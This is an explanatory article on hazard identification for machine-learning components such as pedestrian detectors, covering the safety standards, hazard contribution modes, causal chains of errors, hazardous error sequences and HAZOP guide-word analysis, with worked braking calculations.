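# Hazard identification for machine learning components in safety-critical systems

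## Hazards, trained components and the safety lifecycle

Hazard identification is the part of safety engineering in which engineers list the states where a system could injure people or damage things, trace what might cause each state, and work out what the design has to prevent. Its methods were developed for machines and programs whose behaviour someone had specified in advance. A machine learning component instead learns its behaviour from data or by trial and error, without anyone writing it as explicit rules. Such components detect pedestrians for cars, help to read medical scans and control robots. They can contribute to an accident even when their code runs as its programmers intended.

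An invented example can explain most of the vocabulary. A car has automatic emergency braking. A camera sends images to a pedestrian detector, which passes the position of each person it finds to a program that decides whether to brake. At dusk, a man in a dark coat steps off the kerb. His outline barely stands out from the road behind him, and the detector gives him a score just below the threshold for "pedestrian". The braking program receives an empty list, so the car does not brake. The engineers who examine the car afterwards find no bug, broken wire or corrupted memory. When they feed the same image to the detector again, they get the same score.

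Low light is a known weakness of such systems. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) notes that detectors using ordinary colour cameras lose accuracy as the light changes. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) says that emergency braking that combines a camera with radar works in most situations in good light but fails at night, when most pedestrian deaths occur, and argues for adding a thermal camera. In May 2024 the US road safety regulator adopted a rule that, from 2029, extends the required operating conditions to light below 0.2 lux, roughly that of a full moon.

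### A hazard belongs to the whole system

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The committee calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates, so a safe car may still hurt someone.

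The *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A chemical plant that releases a toxic cloud is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the cloud out to sea. An important rule here is that a hazard must describe the system as a whole and must not name a component. "Brake failure" and "the detector misses a pedestrian" are therefore possible causes of a hazard, not hazards themselves. The hazard in the dusk case is that the car does not keep a safe distance from a person in its path.

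The rule matters in practice because analysts who write the detector into the hazard will look for faults in the detector and may overlook worn brakes, a dirty windscreen or a driver who has stopped watching the road, any of which can put the car in the same state. The textbook chapter *Safety* makes this argument with a delivery robot that drives too fast while not recognising pedestrians. The cause could be a wrong prediction, a bug in the speed controller or a fault in the brakes. *Safety* concludes that a trained model on its own cannot be unsafe. If the car's detector were used to count shoppers on video, missing a person would only make the count too low by one. If the car's speed were limited at dusk, it might be able to stop in time even with the same detector.

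Engineers also need words for what goes wrong inside a system, and many of them take these from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is the event in which a system departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is whatever people judge to have caused the error. At dusk the failure is the braking that does not come, and the error is the empty list in the braking program. Many errors never become failures: had a radar reported the man, the car could have braked in spite of the list. (Machine learning engineers use "error" more loosely, for any wrong output, and call the share of wrong outputs the error rate.)

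The fault is harder to name because the code does what its design says. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can also fail because the specification did not adequately describe the function, so one could call a shortage of dusk images in the data a development fault. Road vehicle standards now use a separate term, which makes sense only with some understanding of how a detector is built.

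### Training and the conditions of use

Engineers usually build a pedestrian detector by supervised learning. They collect images, called the training data, and people draw a box around each pedestrian and label it. An algorithm then adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network to lower a loss function, which measures the network's mistakes on those images. Engineers use a second set of images, the validation data, to choose between candidate networks and decide when to stop training. They keep a third set, the test data, aside until the end to estimate how often the finished network errs on images that were not used to develop it. Safety engineers, however, use "validation" to mean checking that the finished system serves its safety purpose.

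After training, the engineers freeze the model's parameters and install the trained model in the car. It is a fixed mathematical function that turns an image into a list of boxes. A flight controller learned in simulation is trained differently, by an algorithm that tries out actions and adjusts the controller to collect more reward, but it can also end up as a fixed function.

The error rate on the test data is a good guide only while the car meets similar conditions. A distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the data a model meets in use, and the National Academies committee traces it to three causes. The training data may cover some of the intended conditions poorly. They may come from a simulator that differs from the real world. Or the mix of cases may change. Training tends to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so errors increase when the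 rare cases become common. This can happen, for example, when a veterans' hospital adopts a model trained on a university hospital's patients.

Engineers limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, which specifies the roads, weather, light and speeds in which the system is meant to work. If the domain of the braking car includes dusk and nearly all its training images were taken around midday, the miss is an example of the first cause. If the domain ends at sunset, the car needs a way to detect that the sun has set. The committee points out that such a check often depends on a trained component too, so it will sometimes be wrong.

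A functional insufficiency, as distinct from a fault, is a shortfall in a function's specification or performance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from such insufficiencies, while an older standard covers faults. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into unsafe behaviour. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, written shortly before the final standard appeared, describes it as a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. In the dusk case, the insufficiency is weak detection of people who contrast little with their background, and the triggering condition is the fading light combined with the dark coat.

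The same triggering condition can lead to missed obstacles or to false alarms. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports tests of a system in which a camera confirms or rejects possible obstacles. About 77% of its confirmations were correct by day, but only 27% were in the evening, because street lamps and reflective surfaces produced extra edges in the image. The system still confirmed every real obstacle in the evening, though that sample had only 92 cases and the designers had set the threshold low so as to miss almost nothing. False alarms create a different hazard from misses, because a car that brakes hard on an empty road endangers whoever is driving behind it.

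### The conventional order, and what training changes

Safety engineers settled on an order of work long before machine learning. The National Academies committee lists it as hazard analysis, risk assessment, mitigation, safety requirements, design, verification and validation, then maintenance and monitoring, with documents for certification. Engineers often draw the middle of this sequence as a V. They break requirements into increasingly detailed specifications down the left side, build at the bottom, and test each level against the corresponding specification up the right side. They begin with hazards because a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix once the system exists.

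The order also lets a reviewer trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps to control. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the makers of the braking car would start from the hazard and set a safety goal, such as braking for people in the car's path. They would give the goal one of four integrity levels, from A to D, according to the risk, and every safety requirement derived from the goal would inherit that level.

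In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the first edition of the standard to find where a trained component would break this chain. Their central point is that the left side of the V assumes engineers can specify each component completely. A training set is not a complete specification, because it holds only some of the inputs the component will meet. A better written specification would not obviously help, because people learn categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, and rules capture them only in part. A rule that pedestrians must be less than nine feet tall can eliminate some false detections, but it is not enough to identify a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues concluded that perception may need machine learning, and that the standard should not require complete specifications for such functions.

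Training brings two further changes. Engineers know the component's behaviour only after training, and a second run on the same data may produce a different function, so that parts of an earlier safety assessment no longer apply. They must also expect the component to fail sometimes. They can estimate its error rate from test data, but the estimate carries only a statistical guarantee, the rate on the road may differ, and the dangerous cases are often rare and under-represented in the data. Salay and colleagues doubted that more data alone would ever bring the rate low enough for high-risk functions. They recommended protection outside the model, such as using several recognisers trained on different data or limiting the component's choices to a fixed set of safe actions.

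They also found the standard's idea of a hazard too narrow. ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, which leaves out the driver who trusts an assistance system too much and stops watching the road, although nothing has malfunctioned. Their account of failures now looks coarse. They held that all faults in a trained component have the same effect, an incorrect output for some input, and that failure analysis could therefore go on as before. That is partly true, but missing a pedestrian and detecting one who isn't there lead the car into different hazards.

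Salay and colleagues assessed whether the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units suit a trained component, and judged that about 40% do not apply at all. This figure is easy to misread, because it mostly reflects how closely the standard was tied to hand-written code. For example, one of the techniques that do not apply is a rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose. A neural network cannot follow that rule, but this does not make anyone less safe.

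The second edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), does not mention machine learning in its list of main changes and still covers only malfunctioning behaviour. ISO dealt with the matter in other documents, first ISO 21448 and then *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which it marked for revision in February 2026. A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety certification company UL Solutions forecasts that this edition will adapt the software part to machine learning and appear no earlier than 2027.

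The National Academies committee, describing the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, reached much the same diagnosis for safety-critical systems in general. It treats the training examples as the specification, so it says designers should state how much data a component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary, and should demand much lower error rates in the scenarios where a mistake does most harm. The committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier, a figure from a 2019 paper, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly expect of a critical system. The comparison is loose because the accuracy is measured per photograph, while engineers usually state the error rate per hour of operation, and a car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian. Still, no plausible conversion between the two measures would make up the difference,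 and the committee does not think that machine learning methods alone can close the gap.

The committee is less clear about the remedy. In one finding, it calls for components that maintain a verified accuracy throughout their operational domain. Elsewhere it accepts that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and relies on the design of the surrounding system to compensate. The second position is the safer basis for hazard analysis because it requires engineers to ask what the car does when the detector is wrong.

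### Two questions

Analysts can easily confuse two questions: which hazards the system has, and how a particular model contributes to them. They can ask the first before anyone has collected an image, because "the car does not keep a safe distance from a person in its path" is a hazard however the detector behaves. They can make informed guesses about the second early on, from what they know of cameras, similar models and the planned data, and these guesses help them decide which data to collect. But engineers have to run the trained network to find out whether it misses people in dark coats at dusk, and how often. Some uncertainty remains even after testing. For example, tests of whether a component can recognise unfamiliar inputs assume that the unfamiliar inputs engineers thought of resemble the ones that will turn up, and the National Academies committee notes that nobody can check this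 before the system is in use.

ISO's documents for road vehicles divide the work the same way. ISO 21448 covers hazard identification in one clause and insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the next. ISO/PAS 8800 covers what can go wrong in the trained element and leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

Analysts ask the questions in order but may have to return to either one. Retraining the detector always reopens the second question and can reopen the first, which is one reason lifecycles designed for machine learning run in loops. Leveson and Thomas likewise expect later steps of an analysis to add to the list of hazards. If a team had listed only the failure to stop for a person, and then saw evening results like those of the radar and camera system, it would have to add hard braking on an empty road. It would then have to give the people training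 the detector a new safety requirement that limits false alarms in poor light.

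## How a trained model contributes to a hazard

A pedestrian detector can contribute to an accident through accurate outputs as well as mistakes. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) sets out the ways a trained component's output can bring a whole system into a hazardous state, and half of its categories are for accurate outputs.

### Accurate outputs that lead to harm

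Smith and colleagues sort outputs by accuracy and by expectation. An output is accurate if it lies close enough to the truth or, for a controller that learned by trial and error, to the action that earns the most reward. Performance is expected if the component does in operation what its developers saw it do when they validated it. This gives four hazard contribution modes, with an example of each:

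| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | A lane-keeping system measures its distance to a lane marking correctly, but the marking is no longer valid | Sensor errors add up, so the system places the lane boundary further away than it is and the car leaves its lane |
| Unexpected performance | An uncrewed aircraft banks left, as training rewarded it for doing, where the rules of the air require a right turn | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

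In the lane-marking example, the training data contained no temporary or removed markings. During roadworks, the old line is still faintly visible. The model detects it and accurately estimates the distance to it, so the car follows it into the neighbouring lane. A tester who compared only the estimated and true distances to that line would find no error.

An uncrewed aircraft has a collision-avoidance function that learned by trial and error. Training rewarded banking left because it is a good way out of many encounters. When a crewed aircraft appears head-on at short range, the rules require both aircraft to bank right, and the human pilot does so. The uncrewed aircraft banks left, which takes it towards the same side because the two are facing each other. Its output is accurate only by the measure used in training. More training with the same reward would not remove the left turn, so someone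 has to notice that the reward leaves out the rule to bank right.

Smith and colleagues want analysts to use the modes alongside failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for listing how each part can fail and the effects of each failure. A part can cause harm without failing, and not every failure is harmful.

The distinction between expected and unexpected modes is harder to defend. Smith and colleagues concede that there is little conceptual difference between the two, but keep the distinction because the remedies differ. Developers can largely prevent the expected modes through data, training objectives and tests, while handling the unexpected ones depends more on monitors and backup functions during operation. But their examples show that the label depends on what the developers had thought of, so it can change without any change to the model. They count removed lane markings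 as expected, although the training data contained no examples of them, and the pedestrian in dark clothing as unexpected. A team that had read about detectors in low light would surely have expected the detector to miss that pedestrian.

### An accurate output, an acceptable one and a safe one

Engineers can judge a model's output against three limits, which can differ. In an invented example, a car is braking for a man 30 metres ahead, and the model estimates his distance. Its developers call an estimate accurate if it is within 1 metre of the true distance. The written requirement allows an error of up to 3 metres. At its present speed, however, the car will stop in time only if the model overestimates the distance by no more than half a metre.

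If the true distance is 30 metres, an estimate of 30.8 metres is accurate but unsafe. An estimate of 32 metres is inaccurate and unsafe, even though it meets the requirement. An estimate of 34 metres fails the requirement. An estimate of 28 metres is as inaccurate as one of 32, but it only makes the car brake a little early. Smith and colleagues show the same combinations in a diagram, where the safety threshold crosses the band of accurate outputs on one side.

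The accuracy bound is a property of the model, the requirement is what somebody specified, and the safety threshold follows from the physics of the whole car. If the driver slows down, the threshold moves outwards even though the model has not changed. Another hazard, such as hard braking with a lorry close behind, sets a threshold on the other side. If the requirement is looser than the threshold, as it is here, it is wrong, and a model that meets it can still contribute to a death. Smith and colleagues say that engineers must derive the model's threshold from the limits of the whole system, but they do not say how.

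### From a gap in the data to an unsafe action

The modes classify dangerous outputs. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces how an erroneous output comes about and what else has to go wrong before it does harm. He adapts the older chain of fault, error and failure from Avižienis and colleagues. Applied to the man at dusk, his chain runs as follows:

1. The training data or the design of the model has a limitation. Here, few training images show people at dusk.
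2. The limitation leaves an insufficiency in the trained model, which separates dark figures from dark roads poorly.
3. An input brings the triggering condition, in this case fading light and a dark coat.
4. The model produces an erroneous output: it draws no box around the man.
5. No later check, such as a comparison with radar data, makes up for the error.
6. The system takes an unsafe action, or omits a necessary one, and breaches the safety goal of braking for people in the car's path.

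Analysts can follow the chain forwards from a suspected insufficiency or backwards from a failure found in testing. Developers can also intervene at any link. Better data can address the early links, and checks during operation can stop an erroneous output from leading to an unsafe action. Burton points out that such checks tend to catch false alarms more easily than misses, though misses may be more critical. He therefore suggests that developers might accept some sporadic false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. For a car with traffic close behind it, this exchange moves risk from one hazard to another, and Burton treats the whole task as balancing safety goals that can conflict.

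To say exactly what a breach is, Burton uses a contract. For every input *i* that meets the assumptions *A*, the system's output *M(i)* must satisfy the guarantees *G*:

*A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))*

The assumptions might include a working camera and a road inside the operational design domain. The guarantee might be that the system correctly detects every pedestrian within the critical range often enough in any sequence of *N* images to avoid a collision. Nobody can check this for all inputs, so engineers set a minimum probability that the guarantee holds. Ideally they would weight each input by how often it occurs on the road, but they never fully know those weights. They instead divide the number of failures by the number of inputs tested, which treats all inputs as equally likely.

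Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians at dusk and 1% at other times. If dusk makes up 1% of the test cases but 5% of the encounters on the road, the measured miss rate is about 1.2%, while the true rate is about 2%. Burton therefore calls any measured failure rate for such a system an approximation.

Burton's chain fits the case of the removed lane marking less well, because it requires an erroneous output. Whether the output was erroneous depends on the guarantee: the model fulfilled a guarantee to measure the distance to the marking, but broke a guarantee to find the boundary of the lane now in force. Burton says it is essential to argue that the requirements have no such gaps, but he does not develop that argument. An analyst who uses his chain therefore has to examine the guarantees separately to avoid overlooking accurate outputs that cause harm.

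### Where the limitations come from

The first link of the chain, a limitation in the data or the model, is very broad. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) makes it more specific by listing 24 root causes from the literature. The paper calls these "AI hazards", although problems such as wrong labels are possible causes of hazards rather than hazards themselves.

Nine of the 24 arise when developers collect and prepare data. They include wrong labels, too few examples of rare cases, and synthetic images that differ from real ones in ways that affect the model. Another is using test data for training, which, unlike the others, hides the model's faults by inflating the test result. Analysts can also enter such data faults in a worksheet and assess them one by one.

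Six causes lie in the model and its training. For example, a model may fit its training images too closely, react strongly to tiny changes in the input, or assign high confidence to wrong outputs. Three more appear once the system is deployed: operational data that differ from the test data, inputs that drift away from the training data over time, and changes in the correct output for the same input. Roadworks can cause this last change, because an old line may look the same but no longer mark the lane. The remaining six are mostly planning problems, such as a badly specified operational design domain or too high a degree of automation.

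It matters which cause is at work, because the remedies differ. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and the car industry, explain this with three errors that are inherent in learning. ("Error" here has its machine learning sense of a distance from the ideal function.)

- Approximation error is the distance between the ideal function and the closest one that the chosen type of model can represent.
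- Estimation error is the further distance that arises because the training data are only a sample.
- Optimisation error arises when the training algorithm stops at a function that is not the best one available for those data.

More images of people at dusk would reduce the estimation error, but they would not help much if the network is too small to represent the difference between a coat and a shadow.

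The cause is rarely clear from the symptom alone. Schnitzer and colleagues cite evidence that standard detectors recognise pedestrians with lighter skin more reliably than those with darker skin. The cause could be the choice of images, their preparation, the loss function, or a performance measure that doesn't show differences between the groups.

Schnitzer and colleagues tried their list of causes on a neural network that looks for a dangerous kind of ground fault in power grids from measurements of voltage and current. The lead data scientist and domain expert went through the process in about four hours of interviews, and the paper reports four of the causes. They dismissed discriminatory bias because the data describe only electricity, and kept drift because a grid in another climate produces different signals. For lack of robustness, Schnitzer and colleagues assume an unacceptable test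 result and describe what a team would do next. They conclude that the case showed the framework's effectiveness, but it shows only that people can follow the process, not that the list helps them find causes they would otherwise have missed.

### When errors come in a row

So far, an error has meant one wrong output for one input. But a car that misses a pedestrian in one camera frame can usually compensate by braking a little harder after the next frame. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) defines a hazardous error sequence as a series of errors over time that causes the vehicle to behave hazardously. Its MoSAFE method identifies these sequences by reasoning backwards from the vehicle.

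In the main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a stationary vehicle. If it brakes gently without interruption, it stops 5 metres short after 15 seconds, or 150 frames. Whenever the car loses sight of the obstacle, it stops braking and may accelerate. According to the equations of motion, the car can reach the obstacle only if it goes without braking for a total of at least 1.97 seconds.

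The next step back is the tracker, a program that links detections between frames and keeps a record of an object for a short time after the detector loses it. The tracker can compensate for some of the detector's misses but never adds any. The limit for the car's braking is therefore a conservative limit for the detector too, and fewer than 19 misses in the 150 frames cannot cause a collision in this scenario. This is the kind of safety threshold that Smith and colleagues called for. It describes a pattern of misses over time, which accuracy on single images does not measure.

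The spacing of the misses matters as well as their number. In one calculation, two interruptions of braking totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 metres per second, and so did a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method against real driving software in a detailed simulator, using a shorter braking scenario. Their equations predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. They then simulated several longer sequences of misses, 100 times each. With 23 misses there were no collisions, with 24 the car crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it crashed every time. The prediction erred on the safe side, mainly because the equations assume that the car accelerates as hard as it can while it detects nothing. This is good evidence for the method, but it covers only one scenario, and no collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a collision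 rate of up to about 3%. They also tested only unbroken sequences of misses at the moment the equations identified as the worst, so they did not test whether other patterns are less dangerous.

Once engineers know the hazardous pattern, they need to know how often it will occur. The average miss rate cannot tell them, as a worked illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and harm requires ten misses in a row. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that ten given frames are all misses is

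0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 × 10⁻¹³,

or about 1 in 10 trillion. Now suppose instead that 0.1% of encounters are hard, perhaps because of dusk and a dark coat, and that the detector misses 90% of frames in these and 4.9% in all others. The average miss rate is still about 5%:

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.049 ≈ 0.05.

But the chance of ten misses in a row is now

0.001 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁴,

or about 3.5 in 10,000, which is more than three billion times as high. Practically all of it comes from the hard encounters. In a longer encounter, with more chances for such a run, it rises towards 1 in 1,000, the share of encounters that are hard.

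A test that reports only the average cannot distinguish these two detectors. A test that looks at each encounter may also fail to distinguish them, because a random sample of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of containing no hard ones. The illustration also understates the risk, because it treats misses within an encounter as independent, when consecutive images of the same man in the same light are nearly identical.

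*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle et al., 2022) also assumes independence when it estimates how often an automated car will collide. It multiplies the rate of the car's perception errors by the probability of a dangerous traffic situation. If a detector errs 1% of the time and 1% of driving is dangerous, the product is 1 in 10,000. If all the errors fell in dangerous moments, the answer would be 1 in 100. Darkness can plausibly make errors and danger coincide more often, since it hides pedestrians from both the camera and the driver who might have stepped in. Splitting the estimate by speed and type of road, as the model allows, removes some of the dependence, but only for the conditions that someone chose to separate. According to *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang et al., 2025), ISO 21448 has also been criticized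 for using conditional probabilities incorrectly and relying on probabilities that ignore the particular system.

ISO 21448 calls for analysts to identify triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be neither feasible nor necessary. A detector may miss an object because of something in the background that nobody can describe, and it may be impossible to make a second image that differs only in the suspected cause. They propose dividing the operating conditions into groups, for instance by weather or vehicle type, and measuring the rate of hazardous patterns in each group.

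Czarnecki and Kuwajima are right that a rate can be useful without an explanation, but the worked illustration shows that their proposal depends on how analysts draw the groups. If a group called "dusk" mixes people in dark coats with people in light ones, its average can hide the hard encounters just as the overall average did. To draw the groups well, analysts need at least a good guess about what triggers the errors. Lists of known triggering conditions can help, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept, and grouping a model's observed errors can suggest more conditions.

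### What the categories leave out

All these schemes start from a component's output, which makes some hazards hard to see. The overtrusting driver whom Salay and colleagues described may be reacting to months of correct outputs, and an analyst would find nothing to classify in any single frame from those months. Smith and colleagues also exclude interactions between components, although they acknowledge that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on other components.

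The quantitative methods consider even fewer of the ways a model can contribute to a hazard. Oboril and colleagues exclude planning errors, arguing that a formal safety framework can control them, and Yu and colleagues assume that planning adds little risk because it is mostly deterministic. Neither assumption would be safe for the aircraft that learned to turn left. Yu and colleagues also add up the risks of separate insufficiencies. This gives a cautious estimate when each insufficiency can cause harm alone, because the sum counts any overlap twice. But it omits harm that requires two insufficiencies at once, unless someone lists the combination separately.

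None of these researchers has shown that their categories are complete. Smith and colleagues say theirs are "not intended to be complete". Schnitzer and colleagues call their list initial and say that it mainly covers deep neural networks, and Burton had supervised learning in mind. They illustrate their schemes with cases they chose themselves, and none of them sorts an independent collection of accidents or test failures to check whether any fit no category.

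The four modes cover every output, since any output is either accurate or not and either expected or not. This follows from the definitions and gives little assurance that an analyst will find the outputs that matter, which is difficult because the lists of causes and triggering conditions are open-ended. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty in the environment, in what the sensors observe and in the technical system. It argues that the most severe kind, where people do not know how the relevant parts of the world are structured, cannot be managed from within the system's own perspective. If so, no list of causes for a car on open roads can be proven complete.

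A more modest test would be to have several analysts independently sort the same set of recorded incidents, then count the incidents that fit no category and those on which the analysts disagree. They would probably disagree on some, such as the pedestrian in dark clothing, whom one team would call expected and another unexpected.

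## Guide-word analysis of perception and model outputs

An analyst can use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to identify which outputs of a particular component could be dangerous. A team takes each function or flow in a system, combines it with short prompts such as "no", "more" and "late", and asks what each combination would mean and whether it could lead to harm. The method began at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), and engineers later adapted it from chemical plants to control systems.

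In a plant, the team might start with the pipe that carries coolant to a reactor. "No flow", "less flow" and "reverse flow" are deviations from what the designers intended. For each one, the team records possible causes, effects and existing safeguards, and proposes a change if the safeguards are too weak. In a car with a camera, the team examines flows of data instead of flow through a pipe.

### One row in full

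Suppose the team examines the report of a pedestrian's position, which the detector sends to the braking program, and applies the word "late". It first has to decide what "late" means here. Every report might be out of date when it arrives. If reports are half a second old and a man walks at 1.5 metres per second, he is 75 centimetres from where the car places him. Or the first report might come too long after he steps into the road. These deviations have different causes, so each needs its own row. With invented numbers, the row for a late first report could read:

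| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function and parameter | Emergency braking; position of a pedestrian in the car's path |
| Guide word | Late |
| Deviation | The first report comes more than 1 second after the man steps into the path |
| Situation | Town road at dusk; car at 14 metres per second; man 28 metres ahead |
| Effect | The car brakes too late to stop before it reaches him |
| Hazard | The car does not keep a safe distance from a person in its path |
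| Possible causes | The detector's score stays below the threshold until he is close; the tracker waits for several detections; the computer is overloaded |
| Existing safeguards | Radar; the driver |
| Safety requirement | In this situation, report the pedestrian within 0.8 seconds |

The 1-second limit comes from the car's braking distance. A car travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop. That leaves 14 metres, or 1 second, before it has to start braking, and the requirement reserves 0.2 seconds of that for the brakes to respond. If braking starts after 1.5 seconds, only 7 metres remain, and the car hits the man at about 10 metres per second.

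Only the first of the possible causes lies in the trained model. The team can write the whole row before anyone has trained one.

### Choosing guide words for perception

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted HAZOP because they knew of no method that helps engineers find the safety requirements for a trained component. Existing assurance methods start from those requirements. Their analysis assumes that a team has already identified the hazards of the whole vehicle, and it looks for states in which the car's internal picture of its surroundings differs significantly from reality. The program that makes the driving decisions cannot check this picture against anything else, so it can work correctly and still steer the car into danger.

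They went through eleven standard guide words, dropped two and added one:

| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant object | A detector misses people partly hidden by trees at a crossing |
| More | Reports more elements than are relevant | An aircraft taxiing system picks up joins in the concrete as well as painted lines |
| Less | Misses several elements | A car finds fewer lane markings than there are |
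| As well as | Adds something that is not there | A Tesla displays a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Part of | Misses part of the scene | A car fails to recognise part of the road as drivable |
| Other than | Assigns the wrong class | A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Changes the sign of a value | A pedestrian who is walking away seems to approach |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than safety requires | A car responds when it does not yet need to |
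| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour | An Uber test car identified a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before hitting her |
| Intermittent | Loses and regains an object, or keeps changing its class | The same car repeatedly reclassified her |

Molloy and McDermid dropped "before" and "after" because they care about the content of the car's picture of its surroundings, not the order in which its elements appeared. "Intermittent" could count as a special case of "no", but experience with malfunctions persuaded them that teams should have to consider it separately. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's work on hazardous error sequences supports that choice, since the pattern of missed detections can determine whether a car stops in time. Molloy and McDermid concede that several of the other guide words overlap, and that with experience these might be reduced to false alarms and missed detections.

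The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 also shows why a team needs to know the design of the system around the detector. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement. As a result, it predicted at one point that she would travel along the turning lanes, although she was crossing the road. Reclassification would have mattered much less in a system that kept the record.

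The analysis treats weather and light as causes, for example when they obscure lane markings, but they can also lead to requirements. Rain and fog change the noise in the light that returns to a laser scanner, so a car could detect from this change that its sensor is impaired, and slow down. For the model itself, Molloy and McDermid note that neural networks tend to find patterns that are not there and to misinterpret geometric illusions. They suggest training on more scenes without straight lines and right angles.

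Their partial analysis of a road vehicle covers lane centring with a camera, cruise control with radar and some related functions. For lane centring, they examine six parameters, such as lane markings and the curvature of the road ahead. They list 26 deviations and consider each one on motorways, other main roads and urban roads. If the car recognises too few lane markings, for example, it may drift across lanes on a motorway or into oncoming traffic on the other roads.

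The tables show that the procedure works, but they are less useful for deciding how to train a model. They omit the derived safety requirements, which the method was meant to find, and the text discusses only a few of them. Many rows give the cause as "incorrect interpretation of camera data", which covers everything that can go wrong inside the model. The tables for lane centring and cruise control have no entries for the guide words "late" and "early". The table for emergency braking also seems to swap two effects. It lists braking too early as the effect of the radar overestimating a distance, and braking too late as the effect of underestimating it. The reverse is true, as the cruise-control table shows, so a team that copied these rows would guard against the wrong error.

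### Timing hazards around a mammography robot

Molloy and McDermid used the original HAZOP guide words for images because SHARD, a later variant for computer systems, assumes simple flows such as single numbers. SHARD has only five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applied these five to the services that a robot provides, where a small set of words fits better.

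The robot has two arms that hold a patient with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot do this because of the radiation. Thermal sensors track the patient's posture, and force sensors help control how firmly the arms support her. Stefanakos and colleagues worked with radiographers, roboticists and people with spinal injuries to draw the procedure as a diagram of eight steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They then analysed the diagram using SHARD and a method that examines control actions. The guide word "early", for instance, covers a robot that responds before a condition of the task is met.

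Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states, not from broken components. They turned these findings into requirements that make safety depend less on a person acting at the right moment. The pattern of hazards is plausible for a machine that holds one person while another operates it, but it partly reflects the prompts, since two of the five guide words are about timing and the second method also includes questions about it.

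### From the vehicle down to its training data

To find the cause of a failure like "incorrect interpretation of camera data", a team has to examine how the model was built. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends the guide words to model development. Its example is an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock with its camera and steer into it. The paper's method, HILLS, analyses the vehicle at three levels.

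The system-level analysis is close to an ordinary HAZOP and covers the user, the hardware and the flow of data. For example, if no data arrive from the camera, the vehicle takes no action and the current pushes it off course. Possible safeguards are acoustic guidance, a monitor that detects blank images, and a rule to keep the maximum safe distance when uncertain.

The machine learning lifecycle level covers steps such as collecting data, labelling, setting the training parameters and deploying the model. At this level, Qi and colleagues give some existing guide words new meanings. For example, "less", which once meant too little liquid, now means too little data. They also add words, including "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which refers to interference by an attacker. The third level is the inside of the network, which they divide into layers or, for larger networks, blocks of layers.

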